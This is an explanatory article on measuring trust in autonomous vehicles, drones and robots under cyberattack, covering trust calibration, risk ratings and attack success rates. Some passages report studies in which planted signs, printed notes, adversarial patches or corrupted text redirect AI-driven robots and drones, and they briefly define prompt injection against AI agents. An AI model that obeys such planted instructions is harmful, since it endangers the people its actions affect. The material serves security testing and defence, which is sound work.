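# Measuring trust in autonomous systems under cyberattack

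## Trust, trustworthiness and what an attack changes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without continuous human control, such as a driverless car, delivery drone, warehouse robot or software agent. People who buy, license or ride in such systems need to know how far to rely on them. Engineers usually answer with test results and operating records, such as miles driven, hours between failures and errors per thousand tasks. Those figures describe how a system performs when nobody is attacking it. Someone who tampers with its sensors, messages, software or instructions can make it behave in ways that ordinary tests never revealed. Measuring trust under cyberattack means finding out how far people can still reasonably rely on a system when someone is tampering with it.

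Autonomy and artificial intelligence overlap but are not the same. In their 2026 review, *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues give the examples of a rule-based autopilot, which is autonomous without AI, and a recommendation engine, which uses AI without being autonomous. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes automated machines, which pursue preset goals in a largely predictable way, from autonomous ones, which learn and adapt, so their actions become harder to predict over time. By that definition, a rule-based autopilot would hardly count as autonomous. The review's broader definition is more useful for security because an attacker can mislead both rule-based autopilots and ones that learn.

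### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is the willingness of a person or machine (the trustor) to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the property of the system that justifies this reliance for a stated task and conditions. Neither guarantees the other. Lipps, Scharwatz and Collier point out in *On the Establishment of Trust* that people may not place more trust in a technically more trustworthy system, because they may have no way to interpret the technical assurances.

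Researchers disagree about what trust is. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, treats it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other researchers cited in the review define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to the definition above. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. Usage logs are therefore a poor measure of trust. In Lee and See's example, an operator trusts the automation but does not have time to switch it on. Devitt gives the opposite case, people who accept privacy policies they do not trust because the service is too attractive to refuse.

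Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on computer security, requires a trustworthy system to do everything its users expect, do nothing they do not expect, and come with a compelling basis for believing both. These conditions must hold despite component failures, attacks, operator errors and software flaws. A system that behaves perfectly still falls short of this standard if nobody has good evidence that it does.

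Calibration is the match between how much a trustor trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is. The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of over-trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See pair it with a case of under-trust, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) describes the same error in a car, where a distrustful driver keeps control although the automation could drive more safely.

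An attack can make trust miscalibrated without any change in the trustor. Suppose a driver's trust matches the car's abilities exactly, and someone then starts sending counterfeit satellite signals to the car's positioning receiver. (Sending a system false signals or messages that it accepts as real is called spoofing.) The driver now over-trusts the car. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust follows changes in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Under attack, resolution may matter more than the driver's average level of trust, because capability can drop within seconds and with no visible sign.

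### The search for a measurable definition

These definitions don't specify what an evaluator should measure. Máté and colleagues looked for an agreed, measurable list of trustworthiness characteristics but did not find one. They reviewed 128 works, of which 112 came from a manual search with citation tracking and 16 from 343 database records screened with the help of a language model. The frameworks in this literature range from five characteristics to more than forty. Nearly all treat reliability and safety as fundamental, and security appears in every field the reviewers examined, though the threats considered differ. Work written specifically about autonomous systems tends to be abstract. The frameworks with usable metrics come from neighbouring fields such as trustworthy AI, and these do not fully cover machines that make decisions with little human oversight.

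The reviewers attribute the disagreement to differences in what authors count as an autonomous system, which aspect of autonomy concerns them most, whose point of view they adopt, and how critical the application is. Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows why point of view matters. Owners want it to clean properly, return to its dock and keep its camera footage private. In the reviewers' analysis, safety, security and accountability are not among the owners' concerns, but a certification agency needs evidence on all three. A trust measure based only on owners' concerns would therefore omit security, except for the privacy of the footage.

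Máté and colleagues build a core with two parts from the common ground. Ability is the system's capacity to dependably do what it is intended to do, and it includes security and resilience (the ability to keep working during an attack and to recover after it). Assessability is the extent to which the people concerned can check that behaviour and justify their confidence in it, which is close to Schneider's demand for a compelling basis. The reviewers leave out benevolence and honesty, which older models of trust between people include, arguing that a machine cannot intend good or be honest as a person can.

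They had to interpret earlier works to sort them under the two headings, and they offer the result for inspection, not as proof that the field has converged. Nobody has yet validated the model empirically, and the metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability. The division is still useful for security work, because an intruder who only alters a robot's logs may leave its ability intact for the moment but take away the owner's means of confirming it.

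### Why an attack differs from a fault

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used classification in which faults may be random or deliberate, so an attack formally counts as a fault. Random and deliberate faults need separate treatment in measurement because of how engineers estimate reliability.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) starts from the input space, the set of all inputs a system might receive. A fault corresponds to a subset of that space, and the system fails whenever it receives an input from that subset. In ordinary use, inputs arrive with fairly stable probabilities, known as the operational profile. As long as the profile stays stable, last year's failure rate is a fair estimate of next year's.

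Suppose a car handles every road scene correctly except one, a road sign with a particular pattern of marks, which comes up by chance once in 10,000 scenes. By most ordinary standards of testing, the car would look good. A tester who runs 1,000 random scenes has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), and would need about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

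Now an attacker learns of the pattern and paints it on signs. If the attacker stages the bad scene in a share *q* of the car's encounters and the remainder follow the ordinary profile, the probability of failure per scene is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.0001.

With no attacker, this comes to 0.0001. With *q* at 1%, it is about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times higher, and for a car driving up to a painted sign it is 1. The software is identical in all three cases. The figure of 1 in 10,000 depended on both the car and a certain mix of scenes, and the attacker has changed that mix. Chance failures also happen on empty roads as well as crowded ones, whereas an attacker can wait until the road is crowded.

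An evaluator cannot rely on a single estimate of *q*, because attackers learn. They abandon methods that fail and invent others that neither they nor the owner had foreseen, which is why Littlewood and colleagues expect no fixed operational profile in security. Their example is an attacker who guesses passwords at random without repeating any. With, say, 10,000 possible passwords, the first guess succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, but after 9,000 failures the next succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000. The owner's log then shows 9,000 repelled attempts and no breach, which is reassuring as a reliability record even though the next guess is ten times as likely to succeed as the first.

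The log may also be incomplete, because the owner may not notice every breach. An intruder who only reads data or waits for a better moment to attack may cause no failure to record.

An attacker can also repeat a successful attack. Littlewood and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities, once found, allow many further breaches with little effort, so breaches arrive in clusters. Identical copies of a system make this worse. Engineers install spare hardware because two independent units that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million. Identical software gives no such protection against an attacker. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports the usual objection that whoever can beat one copy can beat the other. If 10,000 of the imaginary cars each meet one random scene, about one will fail, but all 10,000 will fail if an attacker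 can put the painted sign in front of every car.

The contrast between faults and attacks is less absolute than this may suggest. An ordinary software bug is repeatable too, since it produces the same failure whenever the same input and internal state recur, until someone removes it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate" describes the mechanism of a failure and does not change the owner's uncertainty. The owner still does not know when the next new kind of intrusion will succeed, and probability, understood as strength of belief, is the right way to express that. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche judge the standard reliability models sound for physical hardware faults, roughly sound for most software bugs, and unsuitable for attacks. They object to models that assume independent random events with known distributions, but probability can be used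 without those assumptions.

One proposal for doing so replaces time with effort. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so those years are weak evidence of its resistance. Littlewood and colleagues let *E* stand for the effort an attacker spends before the next breach and define a security function

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system withstands an attack costing effort *e*. Effort here takes in money, hours, skill and experience, including practice on some other system of the same type, and it has no natural unit. The authors called their own work somewhat tentative. Even so, the function has the right form for a security claim, because it ties the probability of holding out to how hard somebody tries.

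### What a valid signature proves

Many autonomous systems act on messages from other machines, and they usually rely on authentication to verify who sent each message. In North America, a connected vehicle broadcasts its position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second. It signs each message with a cryptographic key, and a certificate ties the key to an enrolled device. The receiver can then check that the message came from an enrolled device and that nobody altered it on the way.

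Authentication works very well against outsiders. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) stress-tested messages between aircraft by spoofing them at a density of 50 vehicles per square kilometre. The aircraft rejected all 166,744 invalid messages with authentication on, but accepted 163,874 with it off. Leaving authentication out would be reckless given these results, but the test used spoofed messages that a signature check can catch.

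A false message from a sender with a valid key passes the signature check. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, call such content "authenticated-but-wrong data". *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, lists three possible causes. Someone may use stolen certificates and keys, an attacker may compromise a legitimate device's software so that it alters data before signing, or a sensor may be broken. Any of these can make other vehicles brake hard for no reason.

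The cause still matters for what should happen next. *IPEK* (2026), a scheme in which vehicles assess one another's reports of road events, allows for honest mistakes, which are more likely the further a vehicle is from an event. A scheme that treated every wrong report as a lie would punish honest vehicles for errors of perception. Excessive suspicion can also be physically dangerous. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, Medam (2026) stresses that a car which discards a genuine emergency-braking alert to keep out a forged one has exchanged one safety failure for another, and that a new message arrives every 100 milliseconds, too often for a human to step in. Medam proposes a design and reports no experiments, but the dilemma does not depend on the design.

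Authentication therefore provides evidence only about who sent a message and whether it was altered. The receiver needs other evidence, such as its own radar or reports from other vehicles, to judge whether the content is true and whether the sender is trustworthy.

### Three measurements that can disagree

Lacher, in *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, separates the trust that people place in a system from the trustworthiness of the system itself. Where machines also rely on one another, evaluators have three things to measure:

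- the system's behaviour under attack, for example how often attacks succeed and how quickly it recovers;
- one machine's trust in another, often a score such as cy-trust, a number from 0 to 1 for how far one connected machine should rely on another or on its data;
- people's trust, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires and by watching when people take over control.

The car with the spoofed positioning receiver miscalculates where it is and broadcasts the wrong position under a valid signature. It would fail a test of its behaviour. Neighbouring cars that check only signatures still trust it fully, while those that compare its claimed position with their own radar may trust it less. If the ride is smooth, the passenger notices nothing and trusts the car as before.

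A system can also be trustworthy without being trusted. Devitt observes that a single visible error can end people's trust in an algorithm with a good record, and cites the uncertainty that followed the first fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, although human drivers make fatal errors of perception all the time. A car that resists an attack by stopping abruptly may do well on a security test but frighten its passengers. Nearby cars could also lower their trust scores for it if they classify the sudden stop as misbehaviour.

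## Stating what the system is trusted to do, and against whom

Before measuring trust under attack, evaluators have to write down the task, the operating conditions, the attacker's abilities and the unacceptable outcomes. Without these, a score has no fixed meaning. Suppose a delivery robot stops safely in 95 of 100 trials in which testers jam its radio in an empty car park. That 95% is a poor guide to how the robot would behave on a crowded pavement, or against an attacker who sends false commands instead of noise. It also doesn't measure whether the robot's camera footage is secure, which may be the owner's main worry.

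The same attack can be trivial or lethal depending on operating conditions. In *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) compare an attack on a car's satellite positioning in a car park with the same attack on a highway. They criticise risk assessments that ignore location, weather, road conditions and time of day.

An attacker's abilities include access as well as skill. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe five attackers for a car:

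- the owner, who has unlimited time with it;
- a workshop, which has it for hours or days;
- a stranger, who has minutes or hours;
- an analyst who buys the same part and studies it in a laboratory;
- a remote attacker who runs code on the car without ever touching it.

Analysts easily overlook the owner, who seems unlikely to attack their own car. But an owner who defeats the speed limiter endangers other people.

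### The attack surface

The attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence a system. In a vehicle it includes every external interface, as Grimm (2026) notes in a doctoral thesis. UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment for the approval of new vehicle types and has an annex of known threats. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in that annex, some aimed at the manufacturer's servers rather than the car.

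Attackers can feed false data to sensors without breaking into the system. In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the agreement of those on board. The team broadcast counterfeit GPS signals from the deck until they overpowered the real ones. The instruments then showed a drift that was not happening, no alarm sounded, and the crew changed course to correct it. The equipment stood close to the yacht's antennas, so the demonstration is weaker evidence that an attacker on shore could do the same.

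Attackers can use radio links to reach the software that controls a machine. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. They entered through the cellular connection of its entertainment unit, rewrote the software on one of the unit's chips, and sent commands over the car's internal network to the transmission and brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, so even this attack depended on operating conditions. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

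Ten years later, in September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar way into several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth and all used the same encryption key. An attacker within radio range could hide commands in the settings and gain full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

Attackers can also get into on-board software through functions that engineers built for their own use. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and four attacked a cryptographic computation. Ten studies are too few to show how common such attacks are in practice, but they are a reason to check service and update functions as carefully as the ciphers.

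Relying on many suppliers widens the attack surface further. Hamad and Steinhorst write that a modern vehicle has 70 to 100 electronic control units and over 100 million lines of code. These come from many companies, each of which has to keep its own part patched. They cite the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through a flaw that many users hadn't fixed even though a patch existed.

Attackers can also exploit learned components, such as the network that recognises road signs, without changing any software, as with the painted sign in the previous section. For an AI agent, the attack surface also includes any text it reads, because an attacker can plant instructions there (prompt injection). *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts a car-security method to AI assistants and scores the likelihood of an attack as the average of six factors. One factor is how much the user has to do, scored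 from 3 for an attack that needs no user action to 0 for one that depends on extensive interaction.

### A car that brakes on another car's warning

5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives an example that later sections also use. A car that brakes hard broadcasts a warning to the cars around it every 100 milliseconds until the hard braking ends. It also sends its routine status messages, which show how quickly it is slowing. The car behind checks the signatures, compares the messages with data from its own radar, camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), and decides whether to alert its driver or brake by itself. In an earlier version of the example, the receiving car could only warn its driver. 5GAA added automatic braking so that misplaced trust would directly affect safety.

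An evaluator might claim that, on a motorway in dry weather, the receiving car brakes in time when the car ahead has really braked hard and does not make an emergency stop otherwise, even if an attacker controls one nearby car that holds valid keys. Each part of this claim limits which tests can support it. A trial with forged signatures would be irrelevant because this attacker can produce real ones. Counting only collisions with the car ahead would miss needless stops, which can cause a collision from behind.

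### From damage to a risk number

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) turns such a claim into a ranked list of risks. The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a road vehicle cybersecurity standard that ISO/SAE (2021) published to help engineers keep up with new technology and "evolving attack methods". 5GAA's Annex A applies TARA to the braking car.

The analysts first define the item, including its function, boundaries and surroundings. They then list its assets, meaning the data and parts whose compromise could cause harm, and describe that harm. The warning message is an asset because someone could falsify it. Annex A has eleven damage scenarios, and analysts rate the impact of each as severe, major, moderate or negligible, taking account of safety, money, operation and privacy. Five are rated severe, including one in which the receiving car takes too long to stop and hits the car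 ahead.

Next, the analysts describe threat scenarios and the attack paths that could cause them. In the scenario "tampering of the sending car", the attacker intercepts genuine messages, forges a similar one, and tampers with the channel to the receiving car.

They then rate how feasible each step is. ISO/SAE 21434 includes three example methods for this, and Annex A's ratings fit the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack. Annex A prints a code for each factor, and the standard's example values, as Breier and Hou list them, convert the codes to points. For forging and sending a warning the result is:

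| Factor | Level in Annex A | Points | One level easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one month | 4 | up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert | 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the component | restricted | 3 | public: 0 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | moderate | 4 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | specialised | 4 | standard: 0 |
| Sum | | 21 | |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Forging a warning therefore has low feasibility. Intercepting messages is much easier, with 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5 points, but the attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest step determines the path's rating. If several paths lead to the same threat, the threat is rated by the easiest one.

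The points roughly estimate the effort an attack requires, which is what Littlewood and colleagues wanted measures of security to express. They are not a probability. A high feasibility rating means that an attack would be easy to carry out, but it does not cover whether anyone wants to. An attack with 20 points is also not twice as hard as one with 10.

Finally, the analysts combine feasibility with impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) prints a matrix that reproduces all 13 risks in Annex A:

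| Feasibility | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tampering with the sending car has low feasibility and a severe possible impact, so its risk is 3. Spoofing the sensors and blocking the brakes also have a risk of 3, the highest level in Annex A. The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. Together, the listed protections, which include firewalls, secure start-up and intrusion detection, reduce all three risks from 3 to 2. 5GAA uses risks like these to set the required trustworthiness level, the thresholds that trust in a message must meet before the car acts on it.

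### How much the ratings depend on judgement

Changing the rating of one factor by a single level can change the result for the braking car. If the analysts rate any one of the five factors one level easier, the sum drops to 17 or 18, feasibility becomes medium and the risk rises to 4. If they rate time, knowledge or access one level harder, feasibility becomes very low and the risk falls to 2.

The risk value also depends on the choice of damage scenario. Annex A contains another threat, tampering with the channel between the two cars, with the same three attack steps and the same low feasibility. Its risk is 2 instead of 3 because the analysts linked it only to "messages with fake location", which they rated major, and not to "manipulated perception data", which they rated severe. A false location in a braking warning could reasonably count as either.

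The choice of feasibility method can matter even more. Breier and Hou show that the other two example methods in the standard give every attack that needs physical access a very low feasibility rating. One is based only on whether the attack is made over a network, from nearby, locally or with physical access. The other multiplies four scores, and physical access caps the product at 0.91, below the upper limit of 1.05 for a very low rating. Both methods therefore give the same rating to extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port and extracting a key from a tested security chip.

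*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes how difficult it is to produce realistic and consistent ratings at a parts supplier. According to Breier and Hou, the paper singles out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. Breier and Hou derived their own factor levels from published attacks and did not measure agreement between raters.

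Two studies in neighbouring fields measured how closely assessors agreed. For *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical in 60% of 30 cases and within one level in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how the calculation weighted larger gaps. The researchers argue that differences of one level are unlikely to dominate the final results. That may be true of their scale, but it does not carry over to attack potential, where the step from one month to six months adds 13 points, more than the 11 points covered by the medium and low bands together.

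Agreement was better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), in which eight people rated 25 threats to a payment protocol for AI agents. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. They had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire specified the system architecture to assume for each threat. Both probably raised agreement, although the study had no comparison group without them. Raters can also give different underlying scores that fall within the same broad band.

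Pooling several opinions is another remedy. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked ways of attacking a system. Individuals differed, but their combined answers were more consistent. However, averaging does not correct an error that most of the group shares. Replacing the experts with language models may introduce another error. The five models in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) rated risks 1.66 points lower than human experts on average, so a company that switched from experts to these models could report lower risk even if its actual risk had not changed.

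### Ratings that age

A rating that everyone accepts can go out of date. Breier and Hou give the example of an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip the check on its start-up software or an update. The first attacker may need up to six months to find the right position and timing, which scores 17 points for time. Expertise adds 6 points and equipment 4, for a total of 27, or very low feasibility. Once that attacker publishes the procedure, another attacker may need only a week. Time then falls to 1 point and the total to 11, or high feasibility, even though the chip has not changed. For major damage, the risk rises from 1 to 4.

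The sum also depends on the attacker's access. The 11 points apply to a follower who owns the car or has bought the same part. The sum rises to 15 for a workshop and 21 for a stranger who would have to remove and refit the unit unnoticed. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade. They would also give a component no credit for resistance until its maker supplies evidence, which for the most serious cases means test results.

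AI could make ratings out of date in the same way. If an AI assistant let a proficient person do an expert's work, the forged warning's sum would fall by 3 points and its feasibility would rise from low to medium. If the assistant also cut a month's work to a week and worked out the restricted knowledge from public material, the sum would fall to 12, the feasibility would be high and the risk would be 5. These reductions are calculated from the scale, not observed.

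*GARAGE* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 320 experiments in which eight language models were asked to reconstruct four real attacks on cars, including the Jeep takeover. The models did well on general tactics and worse on implementation details. The best model scored 64.8 and the weakest 29.8. *GARAGE* concludes that judging whether an attack would work on a particular system still takes an expert. The experiments tested models as aids to defenders and did not measure how much time or money an attacker would save, so they don't provide a new number for the table. Because the models' scores varied so widely, an assessment should at least record which AI tools it assumes the attacker has.

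### Attacks missing from the list

A risk assessment can rate only the attacks it lists. Annex A lists failure of the receiving car's radio unit as a damage scenario but links no threat to it, and its 17 attack steps don't include jamming the radio link. It also has no separate entry for an emergency stop with nothing ahead, perhaps the most obvious result of a forged warning, although the general entry on manipulated perception data could cover it. 5GAA offers the annex as an illustration, not as a design for a real car, but a real assessment can have similar gaps.

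How analysts search for threats affects what they find. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two versions of a common threat checklist, one applied to each part of a system and the other to each interaction between parts. Student teams who went through the interactions were more productive and more precise, but the original experiment had found the opposite.

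Language models may help lengthen the list of attacks. The tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* proposes attacks from details such as software versions and hardware interfaces, without relying on a fixed library. Its users can exclude whole classes of attack, including physical attacks and social engineering, and the final risk ratings then omit them.

Hamad and Steinhorst object that analysts do most of this work during design, before they can know about later attacks. Breier and Hou therefore propose reopening a decision when the architecture or the assumed attackers change, when the system gains a new key or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. An earlier test result needs the same review, because the system may no longer face the attacker assumed in the test.

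## Testing vehicles, drones and robots under attack

Once evaluators have described the task and the attacker, they can stage attacks and count how many succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, so its meaning depends on the goal. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign that an attacker has put a patterned sticker on. If the software fails to recognise the sign in a camera image, the attack has succeeded at the component level, because it has fooled one part of the car. The attack succeeds at the system level only if the car drives over the stop line.

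The two rates can differ widely. Passengers care about the second, but the first is much cheaper to measure because it takes only a set of photographs and a computer.

### How a system absorbs an attack

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often published sticker attacks made a detector miss a stop sign and how often they made the car run it. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four object detectors found the sign at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator, where tracking, planning and control software drove a car towards the sign at 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs per speed. In four of the five pairings of attack and detector, the detector missed the sign in 41% to 71% of images. Yet the car never crossed the stop line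 at speeds where it stopped reliably without an attack. The detectors are old and the percentages are out of date, but the reason for the gap between the two rates still applies.

Driving software usually relies on a tracker, which registers an object after detecting it in several consecutive images and drops it only after a run of misses. One setting in the study, taken from Baidu's Apollo driving software, needs four detections to start a track and six misses in a row to delete it. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of images, and each image is independent of the others, the chance that the detector misses it in six given images is 0.6^6, or about 5%. At 98% the chance is about 89%. One of the attacks hid the sign in only 9.6% of images between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake, so the chance of six misses in a row was less than one in a million. However, consecutive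 images look alike, so on a real road misses would probably cluster and the tracker would lose the sign more often than these figures suggest.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, can also counteract an attack, because a sticker that fools the camera may not affect the other sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, therefore treats an attack as a safety risk only if its effect persists after fusion and later processing and changes how the vehicle moves. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a robot arm's bad decisions, although the patch in that study still made every physical run fail.

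In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sticker attacks on traffic signs against four production cars. They drove the cars at 5 mph towards stop signs and speed limit signs on a rooftop car park and checked whether each car displayed the right sign to its driver. They ran 30 set-ups three times each, combining three attack methods, two detectors used to design the stickers, and five pairings of car and sign. The attack failed every time in 28 set-ups and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors that the stickers were not designed for.

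Part of the explanation seems to be memory. The researchers showed the cars a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let *p*ⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch *j*. Treating the stretches as independent,

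P(real sign stays hidden) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ.

With a rate of 50% in each of five stretches, the attack hides the sign on only 3% of approaches.

The formula also suggests that slow tests may make a car look safer than it is. Over 50 metres, a car has about 22 one-second chances to register the sign at 5 mph but fewer than four at 30 mph. An attack that works in 90% of one-second stretches would hide the sign on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

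### How a system amplifies an attack

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because the attacker needs to fool the detector only once:

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ).

Under the same assumptions, this comes to 97%. The car in the previous section that brakes on another car's warning could have the same weakness. If it acts on any single warning it accepts, an attacker who sends ten forged warnings a second needs it to accept only one.

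Tracking does not always protect against hiding attacks either. In the 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that makes its wearer hard to detect. Although nobody had adapted it to the driving software, the pattern led to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

Errors can also build up while a vehicle is moving, because each action changes what its sensors receive next. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two NVIDIA driving models by corrupting the spelling and capitalisation of their text input. On stored scenes, the attack pushed the predicted path off course in 34% of cases for the older model and 12% for the newer one, even though the attacker could try many corruptions per scene. In 50 simulated drives with one random corruption per step, it succeeded in 72% of drives for the older model and 48% for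 the newer one. The two tests define success differently, so their rates can't be compared exactly.

Misleading signs can misdirect robots that read text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested optimised signs on machines that use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. In a drone-landing task, the signs led OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the attacker's rooftop in 73% of still images. The researchers then flew a simulated drone towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. Adding a sign reading "Safe to land" to the debris-covered roof diverted it there in 92% of runs. The still images and flights used different scenes, so flying may not explain the higher rate, but the rest of the system clearly did not stop the attack.

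### Baselines and matched runs

Machines fail without attackers too, and a test has to separate those failures from the attack's effect. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Run the task without an attack often enough to estimate the ordinary failure rate.
2. Repeat it with a harmless stand-in, such as a sticker with a random pattern.
3. Repeat it with the real attack, keeping the route, starting position, weather and simulator settings the same.
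4. Compare the outcomes by severity as well as by number.

Skipping the first step can badly distort a result. The 71% miss rate in the stop-sign study was the average over all distances for a detector called YOLOv2. Beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never found the unaltered sign either. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, is 66%, so the sticker added only about 5 percentage points. The same problem affects newer models. In held-out driving images from Burbano and colleagues, the open model InternVL chose the attacker's target action 33% of the time with no sign and 51% with one.

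Testing with a harmless stand-in patch matters because any unfamiliar object can disturb a robot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks without a patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch and 100% with the optimised one. The presence of a patch therefore accounted for 16 points of the 76.5-point increase. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) found failure rates of 10% to 32% with random patches on a related model, compared with 94% to 100% with optimised ones.

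In tests of written attacks, a harmless note can stand in for the malicious one. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) used "Have a nice day!" Three models had to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets while a printed note lay on the table. An attack counted as successful only if the plan matched the note's instruction, so an ordinary sorting error did not automatically count. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, so these rates may not describe current robots.

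In a moving vehicle, the baseline has to cover the whole drive. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measure how far the car is from its reference path at each moment, with and without the attack, and subtract:

excess deviation = deviation under attack − deviation without attack.

An attack succeeds if the average excess stays above a threshold over a long enough stretch of the drive. This rules out momentary jolts but still captures brief, serious swerves that an average over the whole drive would hide.

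### How bad the failures are

A success rate doesn't distinguish a scraped kerb from a pedestrian's death unless evaluators record severity. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collisions, time off the road, deviation from the route, blocked vehicles and how much of the route the car completes. Evaluators need several measures because an attack may affect only some of them. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches mainly caused driving models to hit something in front of them, while the rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at 0%.

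Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, followed most of the procedure above for a self-driving shuttle that had to overtake another vehicle. The attacks falsified or delayed the shuttle's estimate of its own position. The simulation had 300 runs without an attack and 100 for each form of attack, including these:

| Condition | Collision | Within 0.5 m of the other vehicle | Emergency braking | Completed |
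|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.6% | 8.6% | 25% | 51.6% |
| Sideways error of 20–25 cm | 24% | 11% | 41% | 24% |
| Sideways error of 1 m | 13% | 11% | 76% | 0% |
| Shortest delay tested | 20% | 9% | 20% | 51% |
| Delay of 1 second | 41% | 10% | 16% | 29% |

The larger sideways error stopped the shuttle from finishing any run, but it caused fewer collisions than the smaller one because the shuttle usually braked and got stuck in the passing lane. Which error ranks as more harmful therefore depends on whether they are compared by collisions or by completed runs.

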